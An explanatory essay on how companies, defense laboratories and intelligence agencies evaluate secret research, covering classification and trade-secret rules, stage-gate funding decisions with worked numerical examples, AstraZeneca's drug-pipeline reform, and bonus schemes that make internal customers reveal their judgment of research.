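# Evaluating confidential research in companies, defense laboratories and intelligence agencies

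## What secrecy removes from research evaluation

Confidential research is research whose results an organization withholds from the public. Companies keep proprietary research private to protect their commercial interests, relying on contracts and trade-secret law. Governments restrict classified research by law to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Companies, defense laboratories and intelligence agencies all have to decide which of their confidential research was good and which deserves more money. The usual ways of judging science help them little, because most depend on outsiders being able to read the work.

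Nobody knows how much confidential research exists. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison estimated that the classified literature of the United States was five to ten times the size of the open literature that reaches libraries. He compared about four million clearance holders with 500,000 college professors. The estimate is rough and leaves out corporate secrets. It also includes material such as war plans and diplomatic cables, and most of the pages are surely not research.

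### What open science gives an evaluator

An official can decide whether to fund a university group again without understanding its field, because other people's judgments of the work leave public traces. For example, a group might report a ceramic coating that protects a nickel alloy for 1,000 hours at 1,200 °C, when the best earlier coating lasted 400. Referees review the manuscript before a journal accepts it. Other groups try the recipe in their own furnaces, and rivals with a competing coating look hard for errors. The official can also see whether later papers cite the work and whether engine makers license the coating after some years.

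Some of these traces are worth more than others. Suppose the group's temperature sensor read 50 degrees too high, so that the coating really lasted 1,000 hours at 1,150 °C. A referee sees only the reported numbers and will almost certainly miss the fault. A second laboratory with a different furnace then publishes a result of 450 hours at a true 1,200 °C, which leads the first group to look for its mistake. *Novel processes and metrics for a scientific evaluation rooted in the principles* (2017) calls journal review a "peer-trial" because it is partly secret and ends on a fixed date, while discussion on sites such as PubPeer, where readers criticize published papers, continues for years. The label is harsh on referees, but the point about timing applies to the coating, because the people who caught the error did so after publication and without being appointed by an editor.

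Referees still matter as a filter. In the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005), a workshop report, participants described two controls on open research. Scientists must first win a grant against competitors, then get their results past reviewers. Classified work cannot use these controls in their open form. The participants also distinguished classified research from national security research, much of which is unclassified and goes through the ordinary checks. Peer review also gives research standing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper calling for stricter rules at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that AI companies submit their most significant technical work there because a corporate report does not carry the same legitimacy.

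### Who may see the work, and who decides

A company that makes jet engines and a weapons laboratory working on a military drone could each find the same coating as the university group. The chemistry would be the same in all three places, but the rules about who may look at it would differ. They would be different again if the university group simply never wrote up the result.

| | Who may see it | Who decides | What enforces it |
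|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Employees who need it, and outsiders who sign a nondisclosure agreement | The company | Dismissal, lawsuits for damages or an injunction, and prosecution for theft |
| Classified | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | An official with written authority to classify | Loss of access, dismissal, civil or criminal penalties |
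| Merely unpublished | Anyone the researchers choose to tell | The researchers or their manager | Nothing |

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors lack it. The law protects it only if it is secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Galison, building on a comparison by the government classification officer Arvin Quist, lists guards, badges, restricted access and internal compartments among those steps. An engine maker that let any interested critic read the coating recipe could therefore lose its legal claim to the recipe. A nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which readers promise not to pass on what they learn, lets the company admit a few people without that risk. The company could instead patent the coating, which means publishing it in return for a temporary monopoly. However, *The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning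 Community Should Adopt a More Transparent* (2025) points out that a manuscript posted for open review before the company applies may count as prior art, meaning earlier public knowledge that defeats a patent application.

The American rules for the weapons laboratory come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm to national security is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". A person must meet three conditions to read it. An agency must find the person eligible after a background check, which is commonly called granting a clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure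 agreement. Someone in the executive branch must also determine that the person needs the information to carry out an authorized government function. This last condition, called the need to know, hurts evaluation most, because a rival ceramist who suspects a faulty temperature sensor may hold a Top Secret clearance and still not meet it.

A compartment restricts access further, to a named group of people who already hold clearances. An expert admitted to the drone compartment could thus give an honest assessment of the coating without learning that another compartment has a better one. The order provides for one formal type of compartment, the special access program, for cases where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules for its level of secrecy are not enough. For the most sensitive of these programs, an agency head may limit access within the Information Security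 Oversight Office, the government's secrecy watchdog, to its director.

Redaction removes confidential passages from a document so that the rest can be released more widely. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, so a reviewer can later remove only those. A redacted report on the coating might keep the oxidation chemistry but omit the temperature and the name of the engine. Outside readers cannot tell whether a black bar covers a performance figure or a caveat about the sensor. The order forbids officials from classifying anything to conceal error, inefficiency or embarrassment. Cleared holders of a document may challenge its markings, but only people who can already see a redacted passage can tell whether classifying it broke this rule.

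Secrecy also tends to cover how science is used more than the science itself. Under the order, basic research with no clear relation to national security stays unclassified. Galison writes that methods for separating uranium isotopes remain open until they show "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities, and then become secret. In 1952 officials released the designs and operating performance of single separation units, provided nobody identified them as parts of the production plant. The weapons laboratory might similarly publish the chemistry of the coating but withhold the fact that it goes into a drone. Outsiders could then check the chemistry but would learn nothing about whether the part works.

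### Which checks survive

Secrecy limits replication less than one might expect. The engine maker can give the recipe to a second team with its own furnace, and the weapons laboratory can ask a sister laboratory to repeat the measurement. For decades, nuclear weapons designers could also settle some of their arguments with test explosions. Internal replication is weaker evidence, though, because whoever repeats the work usually answers to the same employer or sponsor. Peer review is still possible if the organization lets reviewers in. Citation nearly disappears, since few people can read the report and fewer can refer to it in public. Adoption stays partly visible in the commercial case, because a competitor can buy an engine and cut open a blade, but few people can examine a military drone this way.

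The greatest loss is criticism by rivals, because secrecy is meant to keep research from them. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists stopped publishing on fission. According to Galison, German scientists therefore spent the war struggling to use heavy water to slow neutrons, when graphite would have worked far better. The physicists' silence was meant to keep a rival in error, but such secrecy also prevents rivals from correcting the research it protects.

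Organizations sometimes try to make up part of the loss. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes software meant to spot new research topics early. The company Loxyn SAS withholds the specification of its detector for commercial reasons and concedes that readers therefore cannot rebuild it. It offers to show 120 judged cases under agreement, together with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a reader can confirm that the file has not changed since the company sealed it. This guards against later tampering but does not show that the original verdicts were right. To check the verdicts, a reader would need the withheld method or a run of correct public predictions.

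Work that is unpublished but not secret has had none of these checks either, but it can get all of them once somebody posts it. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an organization hasn't released a result because a rule forbids it or because nobody bothered. AI companies have unreleased results of both kinds, and they cite competition and safety as reasons for withholding some of their research.

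### Four questions that evaluators confuse

When a manager calls the coating project a success, they may mean that the work was technically sound, that somebody used it, that the use did some good, or that the good would not have come about without the project. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and different people are in a position to check them.

Judging whether confidential research is sound requires experts who can see the experimental records. According to the National Academies' *2019-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2020), the first question the US Army laboratory's director asks the National Academies' reviewers is whether its research matches the technical quality of work at leading institutions, which outside experts can answer. Insiders know the projects in more detail but may be biased, while outsiders know less but have more credibility, according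 to the National Research Council's *Best Practices in Assessment of Research and Development Organizations* (2012). Secrecy worsens this trade-off because fewer outsiders can get access.

The engine division or the drone program can say whether anyone used the coating, because they have the parts lists. But uptake is weak evidence that the research was sound. If the engine runs at 1,050 °C, the division can install a coating with an overstated temperature limit, see no failures and report that it is very satisfied. Good research can also go unused. The National Research Council notes that some first-class laboratories belong to parent organizations that failed to exploit their breakthroughs. Scoring such a laboratory on uptake penalizes it for a decision it didn't make.

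Users can also help assess the benefit if they record how often they replace blades before and after the change, but they judge it by their own mission. The engine maker counts money saved, and the air force counts hours in the air. A citizen may doubt that keeping an armed drone in the air longer is a benefit at all, but can comment only after the research is disclosed.

The last claim is about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. A speaker at a workshop behind the National Research Council's 2012 report defined impact as "What would not have happened if you did not exist", and asked how much society would have missed. Suppose the coating saves the company $3 million a year and stays in service for twenty years, so the research group claims $60 million. If a supplier would have offered an equally good coating eight months later at the same cost, the group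 contributed only eight months of savings, or $2 million, even though its work was just as sound, useful and beneficial.

Estimating the eight months is hard even for open research. Frontier Economics' *Rapid evidence review of counterfactual methodologies to evaluate research & innovation programmes* (2024), written for the British public research funder, explains that evaluators can only estimate what would have happened without support, usually by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. In research, a fair comparison group often does not exist, and a few large successes among many failures make short-run averages misleading. A targeted search for randomized trials, which give the firmest estimates, found one. For confidential research, the comparison group consists largely of competitors who also keep their work secret. Galison recounts that radio astronomers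 have discovered that American intelligence agencies had long known important things about the astronomers' best instruments. Until such a discovery, each side has good reason to think it is the only source of the advance, and to overstate what the world would have lost without its work.

Managers are often less able to answer this last question than they suppose. They know what the project cost and what else the money could have bought, but they seldom know what a rival's laboratory is working on. People who can later read several organizations' files together are much better placed, provided that the files are ever opened and someone can still trace the research to its results. The National Research Council warns that by the time a product reaches the field, so many organizations have worked on it that its link to the original research is often lost. Under the Obama administration's order,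 officials must set a date or event for declassification, ordinarily within ten years and at most twenty-five, with exceptions. Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law and have no expiry date, and a trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it. Even when a date is set, the files may not open on time. Galison reports that in 1995 the Department of Energy held some 280 million classified pages, enough to occupy its reviewers for 9,000 years.

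### Dropping good work and keeping bad work

Any method of choosing among research projects can drop good work or keep bad work. Some errors of each kind are unavoidable because, according to a Canadian assessment quoted in the National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), no existing theory can reliably predict which research will lead to scientific advances or social benefit. Someone evaluating the method would want to know at least how often each error occurs.

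Two hypothetical laboratories each review 100 proposals and continue 32, of which 16 are good and 16 are bad. The first laboratory received 20 good proposals, so it rejected 4 of them. The second received 40, so it rejected 24. Their continued projects look identical because half succeed in each laboratory. To find the difference, somebody has to keep working on the rejected ideas.

In open science, outsiders can revisit abandoned work. If a group gives up on a coating after a sample cracks, a student in another country may read about it in a doctoral thesis and try again. Outsiders cannot read the file that holds an engine maker's abandoned recipe. A former employee is allowed to take general skills to a new job, but not the old employer's confidential knowledge. If another company later succeeds with the same recipe, hardly anyone will be able to connect that success with the engine maker's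 decision to stop.

Bad projects that survive should be easier to spot, because they eventually have to perform, but secrecy delays that test and makes success counts less accurate. If half of the 16 bad projects in each laboratory pass for good because no independent group can repeat the tests, both laboratories will report 24 successes out of 32, or 75 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. Galison cites $2.7 billion spent on the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, an unworkable special access program, and $3.9 billion on the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile. He also argues that the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser rested on assumptions that open international review would have demolished. He may well be right about those assumptions, but governments have also wasted billions on projects that were not secret, and four notorious failures cannot establish a failure rate. His list would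 also miss any bad project that ended in secret and any good one that a manager stopped too soon.

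## Stage gates and the decision to continue a project

Managers must decide whether to keep paying for a project years before anyone can know what it achieved. Many companies use stage gates, which are scheduled points at which managers continue, hold, redirect or stop a project before paying for its next stage. Nobody outside the company needs to see the work, so an engine maker can use the same procedure for a secret coating as for a published one.

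### From idea to launch

The business professor Robert Cooper coined the name "Stage-Gate" in the 1980s, and it is now a registered trademark. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes a search for ideas followed by five stages of work, with a gate before each stage. Suppose a ceramist at the engine maker proposes the heat-resistant coating. If managers let the idea through the first gate, a small team spends a few weeks reading about existing coatings and making a first guess at demand. In the second stage, the team builds a business case by interviewing engine designers, running some furnace tests and estimating costs. The third stage, development, ends with a working coated blade. In the fourth, the team runs coated blades in test engines and makes a trial production batch. The last stage is the launch, after which someone reviews how the product has done.

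Before each gate the team hands in deliverables the company specified in advance, such as furnace results, a cost estimate and a plan for the next stage. The gatekeepers, senior managers from several departments who control the money and staff the project needs next, read them and make the decision. One gatekeeper may be an internal customer, such as the head of the division that would use the coating. For large projects, Cooper's model brings in the leadership of the whole business from the third gate onward, when spending rises sharply.

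Gatekeepers can reach several decisions. "Go" approves the plan and assigns a budget, people and a date for the next gate. "Kill" ends all work and spending. "Hold" means the project is good enough but the timing is wrong or other projects need the same people more. "Recycle" sends the team back because its deliverables were missing or poor. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) adds a "conditional go", which takes effect only if a named event happens, such as a supplier agreeing to make the ceramic powder.

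### Criteria, scorecards and readiness

Companies commonly sort their criteria into two groups. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" is enough to stop the project or send it back. Should-meet criteria are matters of degree, so each gatekeeper scores them, often from 0 to 10, and the group compares the average with a minimum.

An average score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the gatekeepers give the coating 9 for market size, 9 for its advantage over rival coatings, 8 for fit with the company's strategy and 2 for technical feasibility. The average is 7, which clears a minimum of 6, although hardly any of them think the coating will work. A must-meet question about feasibility would have caught this. Averages also hide disagreement. If four gatekeepers all score feasibility at 5, the average is the same as if two give it 1 and two give it 9, but in the second case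 somebody probably knows something the others should hear.

The criteria change as a project advances. For *Industrial companies' evaluation criteria in new product development gates* (2003), Commandeur, Hart and colleagues surveyed 166 managers in Dutch and British companies. At the early screening gates, managers stressed technical feasibility, market potential and intuition. According to the University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 1*, a guide for product developers, 70 to 75 percent of the companies applied technical feasibility when they first screened ideas. Financial criteria mattered most at the business analysis gate and again after launch. Once a product existed, managers considered its performance, its quality and whether the team had kept to its budget. After launch, they also considered customer satisfaction and unit sales. Market acceptance mattered at every gate. The pattern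 held in both countries and across companies of different sizes, so it probably describes managers' practice fairly well. But the survey covers only which criteria managers use, not whether those criteria predict success.

Cooper separates a project's readiness for the next stage from its value to the business. Defense laboratories often express readiness as a technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed. At level 1, somebody has observed the basic principle, such as a ceramic's resistance to oxidation. At level 4, a coated sample has survived in a laboratory furnace, and at level 6, a prototype blade has run under realistic conditions. At level 9, the coating has worked successfully in service.

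The scale measures a technology's maturity, not its value. A coating can reach level 9 and still be useless because it lasts no longer than the old one, while a coating at level 3 that might last ten times as long could be the most valuable thing in the laboratory. The level also doesn't indicate how hard the next step will be, since moving from 4 to 5 may take a month or prove impossible. A coating's level can fall if the air force decides to use it in a hotter engine. Gatekeepers can sensibly use the scale for a must-meet question, such as whether the coating has reached level 6 before the company builds a factory. If they use it to score the research itself, they will favor safe projects that were nearly finished when they started.

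### What paying in stages is worth

Suppose a project has three stages that cost $1 million, $4 million and $20 million. Its chances of passing them are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and a project that passes all three pays $100 million. The chance of passing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 percent, so the expected payoff is $12 million. A company that commits the full $25 million at the start therefore loses $13 million on average.

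If the company pays stage by stage, it always spends the first $1 million. It spends the next $4 million only half the time, which adds $2 million on average, and the last $20 million only one time in five, which adds $4 million. The expected cost falls to $7 million, and the company gains an expected $5 million. The science and the odds are the same as before, so the $18 million difference comes entirely from being able to stop.

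If the gatekeepers at the second gate, just before the expensive stage, wrongly stop 30 percent of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance of success drops from 12 to 8.4 percent. The company spends a little less on the last stage, but its gain shrinks to about $2.1 million. The gain would disappear if they wrongly stopped slightly more than half of the future successes. If they instead approve every project at the second gate, including those that have just failed the second stage, the company loses $1 million on average.

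| Policy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected payoff ($ million) | Expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all three stages at once | 25 | 12 | −13 |
| Pay stage by stage, without errors | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Wrongly stop 30 percent of future successes at the second gate | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Stop nothing at the second gate | 13 | 12 | −1 |

The timing of failures also affects the cost of each approved drug. Roland and Baker, in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, a paper from the consultancy IQVIA, modeled two hypothetical drug companies with the same costs per stage and the same 10 percent chance of taking a drug from its first human trial to an application for approval. The company whose drugs tended to fail early spent $2.9 billion per approved drug, and the one whose drugs tended to fail late spent $3.5 billion.

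Cooper insists that gates are for judging a project's prospects, not for reviewing its past progress. In the example, the remaining $20 million at the second gate buys a 60 percent chance of $100 million, which is worth $40 million after that cost. This would be true even if the team had overspent and already used $30 million, so stopping the project to punish the team would be a mistake. If instead a supplier started selling a similar coating and the payoff dropped to $30 million, a 60 percent chance of it would be worth $18 million, less than the remaining cost. The gatekeepers should then stop the project, even though its science is no worse than before.

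A gate decision is a forecast, and it is poor evidence of the quality of the research behind it. A company can check its gatekeepers' forecasts only by writing down the probabilities and comparing them with outcomes across many projects. If the forecasts are accurate, about 60 percent of the projects given a 60 percent chance of success should succeed. Ten such projects are too few to test this, because even if the 60 percent estimates were exactly right, the number of successes would range from four to eight about nine times in ten.

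### Evidence from surveys of companies

The best-known evidence for the method comes from Cooper and his coauthor Scott Edgett. They run the Product Development Institute, which sells training and advice in the method. Their 2012 study drew on a questionnaire sent to the institute's mailing list and to members of a benchmarking association, and included 211 businesses with usable responses. Each business rated its own new products from 0 to 10 on three measures: profitability relative to research spending, sales against target and profit against target. About 27 businesses counted as best performers and about 37 as worst performers. Of the best, 90 percent had a clearly defined development process, compared with 44 percent of the worst. And 85 percent of the best had written criteria for continuing or stopping a project, more than three times the share among the worst.

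These correlations could easily have other explanations. A profitable business can afford a process manager and a good set of templates. Someone who thinks highly of their company will probably rate both its products and its procedures generously. Because the study measures commercial success, it also cannot show whether the underlying research was sound.

Cooper and Edgett report that in about half of the businesses, gate meetings did not produce decisions and worked more like project updates. Gatekeepers often failed to attend, and only 37 percent of businesses said that gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. These results seem more believable than the more flattering ones because companies have little reason to admit to bad meetings, although consultants can also sell help with fixing them.

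Other survey evidence has the same weakness. Cooper cites a global survey, published in 2023 for the Product Development and Management Association, a professional body, that linked formal development processes to faster development. But a company can develop products quickly and still choose the wrong projects. Better evidence has to come from an industry where outsiders eventually find out which projects worked.

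### AstraZeneca's drug projects

Drug companies keep much of their early research secret, but every candidate drug must eventually pass human trials and satisfy a regulator. Phase I trials mainly test whether people tolerate the drug. Phase II trials test whether it works in a limited number of patients, and Phase III trials try to confirm this in many more. In 2014 the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca published its staff's review of drug projects from 2005 to 2010.

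The review covered 142 AstraZeneca projects, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication. The company's success rate was higher than the industry's in Phase I (59 percent against 48), much lower in Phase II (15 percent against 29), and slightly lower in Phase III (60 percent against 67). Anyone who judged the early research teams by their Phase I results would have thought them excellent.

*At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company evaluated teams by the number of compounds they had in active testing, so teams pushed forward any candidate that met the minimum standard. In 40 percent of the projects that closed because the drug did not work, the team said it had lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Back-up molecules, which are supposed to be insurance, also counted toward a team's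 number of compounds. One project had seven back-ups, which all failed because of the same toxicology finding.

Mene Pangalos, who joined AstraZeneca in 2010 to lead early research, said in a podcast interview (IDEA Collider, *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*) that scientists had become very good at lowering a drug's dose until it passed the safety tests. The drug might never act on its target at that dose, but few teams measured whether it did. When a schizophrenia drug failed, Pangalos would ask whether it had reached the brain, and nobody knew. He also said that AstraZeneca had ranked second in the industry by amount of work and second from the bottom by number of drugs launched.

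In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge projects by its 5R framework, which it defines in a brochure (AstraZeneca, 2021). The right target has a strong link to the disease, and the right tissue means that the drug reaches the intended part of the body and has the right effect there. Right safety means finding harms, as far as possible, before human trials start. The right patients are those who stand to benefit most, and the right commercial potential depends on the size and unmet needs of that group. Pangalos says the company also gave scientists credit for "good kills", meaning well-founded decisions to stop, and had somebody outside Pangalos's organization decide which drugs entered Phase III, so that the early teams could not improve their record by approving their own projects.

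The company reports that the share of candidate drugs that went from preclinical testing to the completion of Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. The starting figure is uncertain, since BioPharma Dive gives an overall rate of 2 percent for the earlier period. Industry conditions do not explain the rise, since the industry average fell from 6 percent to 4 percent, according to an Endpoints News article on Pangalos's departure from the company.

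More recent figures are harder to compare. The 2021 brochure still used the 19 percent figure. In its profile of Pangalos, the Royal Society credits him with helping to raise productivity more than sixfold and to launch over 20 new medicines, but does not explain how productivity was measured. AstraZeneca (2025) announced 16 positive Phase III trials that year, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of trials that failed.

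It is hard to tell how much of AstraZeneca's improvement came from better gates. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail in trials, points out that the company changed target validation, modeling, patient selection and safety testing all at once. It also concentrated on fewer diseases. A drug usually takes eight to ten years from its first human trial to approval, so most of the drugs that finished Phase III between 2012 and 2016 had probably entered human trials before the reform. If so, better gates could have stopped weak drugs partway through, but could not have chosen most of the strong ones.

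Roland and Baker describe similar turnarounds at two competitors. Pfizer's success rate from Phase I to approval rose from 2 percent to around 20 percent over ten years, and Eli Lilly's in Phase III rose from 17 to 78 percent. Both companies had become stricter about target biology and about which projects could advance, so their results give the general approach some support. But Roland and Baker note that companies usually start such reforms when their productivity is at a historic low. Some recovery is likely after an unusually bad run, whatever managers do.

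A company can raise its success rate while producing fewer drugs. If it tests 100 candidates and 4 succeed, its rate is 4 percent. If stricter gatekeepers admit only 16 of them and 3 succeed, the rate is 19 percent, but patients have one drug fewer. The company has saved a great deal of money and may well have chosen correctly, but it cannot tell from the success rate alone.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 using the American public trial registry and regulatory approvals, so it does not rely on AstraZeneca's own count. AstraZeneca won 17 approvals from 129 active substances, or 13.2 percent, slightly below the average of 14.3 percent. These figures do not refute the company's claim of a nearly fivefold improvement, because the period includes years before and after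 the reform and the count starts at Phase I. They do suggest a less dramatic change, in which AstraZeneca recovered from a bad period to reach a respectable record.

The 2014 diagnosis is more convincing than the later success rate. It explains why AstraZeneca looked strong in Phase I and weak in Phase II, and it was embarrassing to publish. Krol notes, however, that it appeared while the company was resisting a takeover by Pfizer, when it was useful to the board to say that the company had made mistakes and was now reforming.

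### Stopping too few projects, or the wrong ones

A common complaint about stage gates is that managers hold the meetings and approve everything, as happened under AstraZeneca's old system. Projects acquire supporters, and nobody in the meeting gains by ending one. Pangalos recalled that as drugs advanced, the scientists grew less confident in them while the commercial staff grew more confident, because their sales forecasts kept rising.

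Defenders of the method reply that this is a failure to use it properly. They recommend written stopping criteria, gatekeepers who control budgets, and rewards for teams that disprove their own ideas. Published goals, such as those Anthropic has set for its safety research, can work as stopping criteria only if missing one has consequences for the project. Pangalos found that teams changed their behavior after he had said no a few times. The defenders' reply is reasonable, but if half of the method's users cannot carry it out properly, the method is partly at fault. A low stopping rate is also hard to interpret, because teams may withdraw weak projects before the meeting.

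Critics also say that gates work against long-range research. Financial criteria almost always do, because they discount later returns. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $100 million that arrives in twenty years is worth about $15 million today. A 60 percent chance of it is worth about $9 million, so gatekeepers would reject the $20 million stage in the earlier example even though the science is the same. Forecasts over such long periods are also weak. According to *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products*, AstraZeneca warned that commercial valuations may be wrong by the time a drug is launched.

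Some companies use a shorter, three-stage process for new technology, with more flexible stages and mostly qualitative criteria for continuing. This protects long-range work from faulty calculations, but it leaves the decision to the gatekeepers' intuition. The AstraZeneca figures are weak evidence that gates can handle such work. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

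The hardest criticism to answer is that a sensible company never learns how often its gatekeepers wrongly stop projects, because finding out would cost too much. Suppose gatekeepers review 100 projects from the earlier example and wrongly stop 30 percent of future successes at the second gate. They stop about 34 projects there, of which between three and four would have succeeded. Finishing all 34 at $20 million each would cost about $670 million and earn $360 million. Finishing only five, chosen at random, would cost $100 million and have a 43 percent chance of turning up at least one success.

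A company sometimes learns from a competitor whether a project it stopped could have worked. If AstraZeneca drops a drug and a rival later wins approval for one that acts on the same target, AstraZeneca's managers can read about it and review their own records. An engine maker seldom gets such news, but it can make sure that a stopped project leaves a usable result. Pangalos calls a failure good if the team showed that the drug reached its target and the patients still did not improve, because then the biological idea was wrong and others can avoid pursuing it. If nobody measured whether the drug reached its target, the company has paid for a trial and still does not know whether to try again.

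## Internal customers as judges of corporate research

Gatekeepers have to judge a project before anyone has used its results. Once the engine maker's coating exists, the engineers who put it on blades can say much more about it. The engine division is the research group's internal customer, a unit of the same organization that should use the group's results. Its engineers are allowed to read the furnace records because they work for the company that owns the secret, so the company can get a user's opinion without telling any outsider. Military and intelligence agencies also ask users to rate research. At an AI company, a safety team's internal customer may be the group that builds the product.

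Companies have other reasons to ask internal customers about research. Researchers often prefer new, interesting technologies that lead to patents, whether or not the business needs them. Top managers may lack the technical knowledge to notice this, and sales figures may arrive five to ten years too late to help.

### Satisfaction, payment, uptake and profit

A satisfaction score is the easiest measure to collect. In *TVP*, a guide to research metrics from the Innovation Research Interchange, Fusfeld recommends a report card of three to five questions that each customer fills in at a quarterly or half-yearly review. The questions might cover whether the project meets the division's needs, whether its dates fit the market, and how it rates overall on a scale from one to five. The answers can reveal that a project is late or that the division's plans have changed. But the division loses nothing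 by giving a five, and it has to work with the same researchers next year. In interviews for *Metrics to Evaluate R&D Groups* (Zettelmeyer and Hauser, 1995), managers complained that such ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

Willingness to pay is the most the division would spend from its own budget on the coating. This is harder to fake, especially if the division could spend the money elsewhere. At Chevron, for example, the operating divisions could buy projects from the company's research division or from outside. But the amount also depends on how rich the division is and how soon its manager wants results.

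Uptake is the use of the coating on blades. The division might like the coating but never use it because certification takes too long, or use it despite disliking it because head office insists.

Profit is the extra money the company makes because of the coating, and it is the hardest of these to measure. Hauser and Katz (1998), in *Metrics*, give the example of engineers who design a car door. A good door helps to sell the car, but so do the other parts, the dealers, the advertising and the state of the economy, so nobody can tell from the sales figures how much the door contributed.

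### Making the customer bet on the research

A company could get a more honest opinion by tying the customer's pay to that opinion. Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt worked out two ways to do this in *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* (1996). In both, the customer chooses part of its own bonus plan, and managers treat that choice as the customer's evaluation of the research.

Their model has a research group and a marketing group, which is the internal customer. Research decides how much effort to put into what marketing needs. Marketing can see the result, but top management cannot judge it. Marketing then also puts in effort, which nobody else observes, and management sees a rough measure of the extra profit. For example, researchers at an oil company the authors knew were trying to get more information out of remote oil fields. The internal customer could tell whether a new data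 compression algorithm sent enough data, but top management could not.

In the first system, marketing chooses what share of its bonus will depend on the extra profit, and research earns more if the share is larger. If *s* is the share, *P* the extra profit and *G* a guaranteed bonus, marketing receives (1 − *s*) × *G* + *s* × *P* on top of its base pay. Suppose *G* is $70,000, and a good algorithm would leave marketing with $80,000 of the profit after the cost of its own effort, but a poor one only $50,000. Marketing will choose the profit if the algorithm is good and the guaranteed bonus if it is poor, so management can tell the two apart without knowing anything about compression.

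The two groups can collude. Betting on the poor algorithm costs marketing $20,000, so research could offer marketing favors worth slightly more than that and collect the larger reward. A colleague of the authors made a similar deal when buying a car. The salesperson said he could be fired over the colleague's low satisfaction ratings, so the colleague raised them in exchange for a year of free maintenance.

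Hauser and colleagues call this "cooperation" and design the bonus plan around it. They set the guaranteed bonus so high that marketing always prefers it to betting on an algorithm, so research must pay marketing to bet. The better the algorithm, the less research has to pay. The following table uses a guarantee of $100,000 and a reward to research of $90,000 if marketing bets its whole bonus. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

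| Algorithm | Cost of research's effort | Profit after marketing's effort | Research pays marketing | Research keeps | Profit after all effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Good | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Elaborate | 45 | 90 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The research group keeps 10 less than the profit after all effort, whichever algorithm it builds. It therefore does best by building the good algorithm, which is also best for the company. The company can adjust base pay so that neither group is overpaid.

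The result is odd as a form of evaluation, because marketing bets its whole bonus on all three algorithms, so anyone who later reads the company's records will find top marks for everything. Only the favors that research did for marketing reflect the difference in quality, and management never sees those favors. The system can lead researchers to choose the right project without leaving any evidence that they did.

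In the second system, marketing forecasts the extra profit and research is paid the amount of the forecast. If the forecast turns out too high or too low, marketing pays a penalty equal to a constant, *k*, times the square of the error. Suppose the good algorithm will earn $100,000 before the cost of marketing's effort, and *k* is 0.05 when amounts are in thousands. If marketing forecasts $110,000, it pays a $5,000 penalty but research gains $10,000, so research can reimburse marketing and still keep $5,000. Raising the forecast further would add more to the penalty than to research's payment, so the two departments stop there.

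If profits are predictable, the forecast is too high by 1/(2*k*). With a penalty ten times weaker, marketing would forecast $200,000 for the same algorithm. This offers an explanation of inflated ratings. The error is the same for every project under the same penalty, so management can still rank projects by their forecasts or subtract the inflation. Uncertain profits complicate this, because cautious employees want extra pay for taking risks. The first system makes marketing bear all the risk. The second can make it bear less if the penalty is moderate, but a very heavy penalty increases the risk.

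Hauser and colleagues proved these results mathematically and did not test them in a company. They assume that the groups can bargain over the rating but not over the research itself. They also assume that management, which no longer has to judge the science, can measure the extra profit by comparing the company's earnings with what it would have earned from the old technology. As the engine coating showed, this is often the hardest thing to know.

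### Three tiers of research

A marketing group can bet on an algorithm that it will use next year, but hardly on mathematics that may lead to one in ten years. Zettelmeyer and Hauser interviewed 43 managers and researchers at ten organizations, including Bell Laboratories, Chevron, Polaroid and the US Army, and found that the organizations judged early and late research differently. Hauser's *Research, Development, and Engineering Metrics* (1998) based mathematical models on these interviews.

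The interviewers divided the work of a research laboratory into three tiers. Their example was a company that wanted to send thousands of detailed three-dimensional images to and from a remote site over a connection that was too slow. In Tier 1, the laboratory explores future tools, such as algorithms that use fractal mathematics to compress images. In Tier 2, it creates the tools by writing the software and building or buying the hardware. In Tier 3, it tries them out in a pilot system. The mathematics itself probably comes from a university, and the business units run the system after the pilot.

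Internal customers mostly judged tier 3 research, because they knew what they needed from a pilot system and would see within a few years whether it worked. In tier 2, managers had to match what researchers could do with what customers would want, and they expected many failures. Interviewees' estimates of the share of money spent on technologies that failed ranged from 20 to 80 percent. For tier 1, organizations relied on committees, other scientists and the researchers' past records. Some counted publications, although a company may not want to publish a valuable idea, and many of the Army's projects were secret. Some also invited advisers from universities and other companies, which one interviewee called "research tourism".

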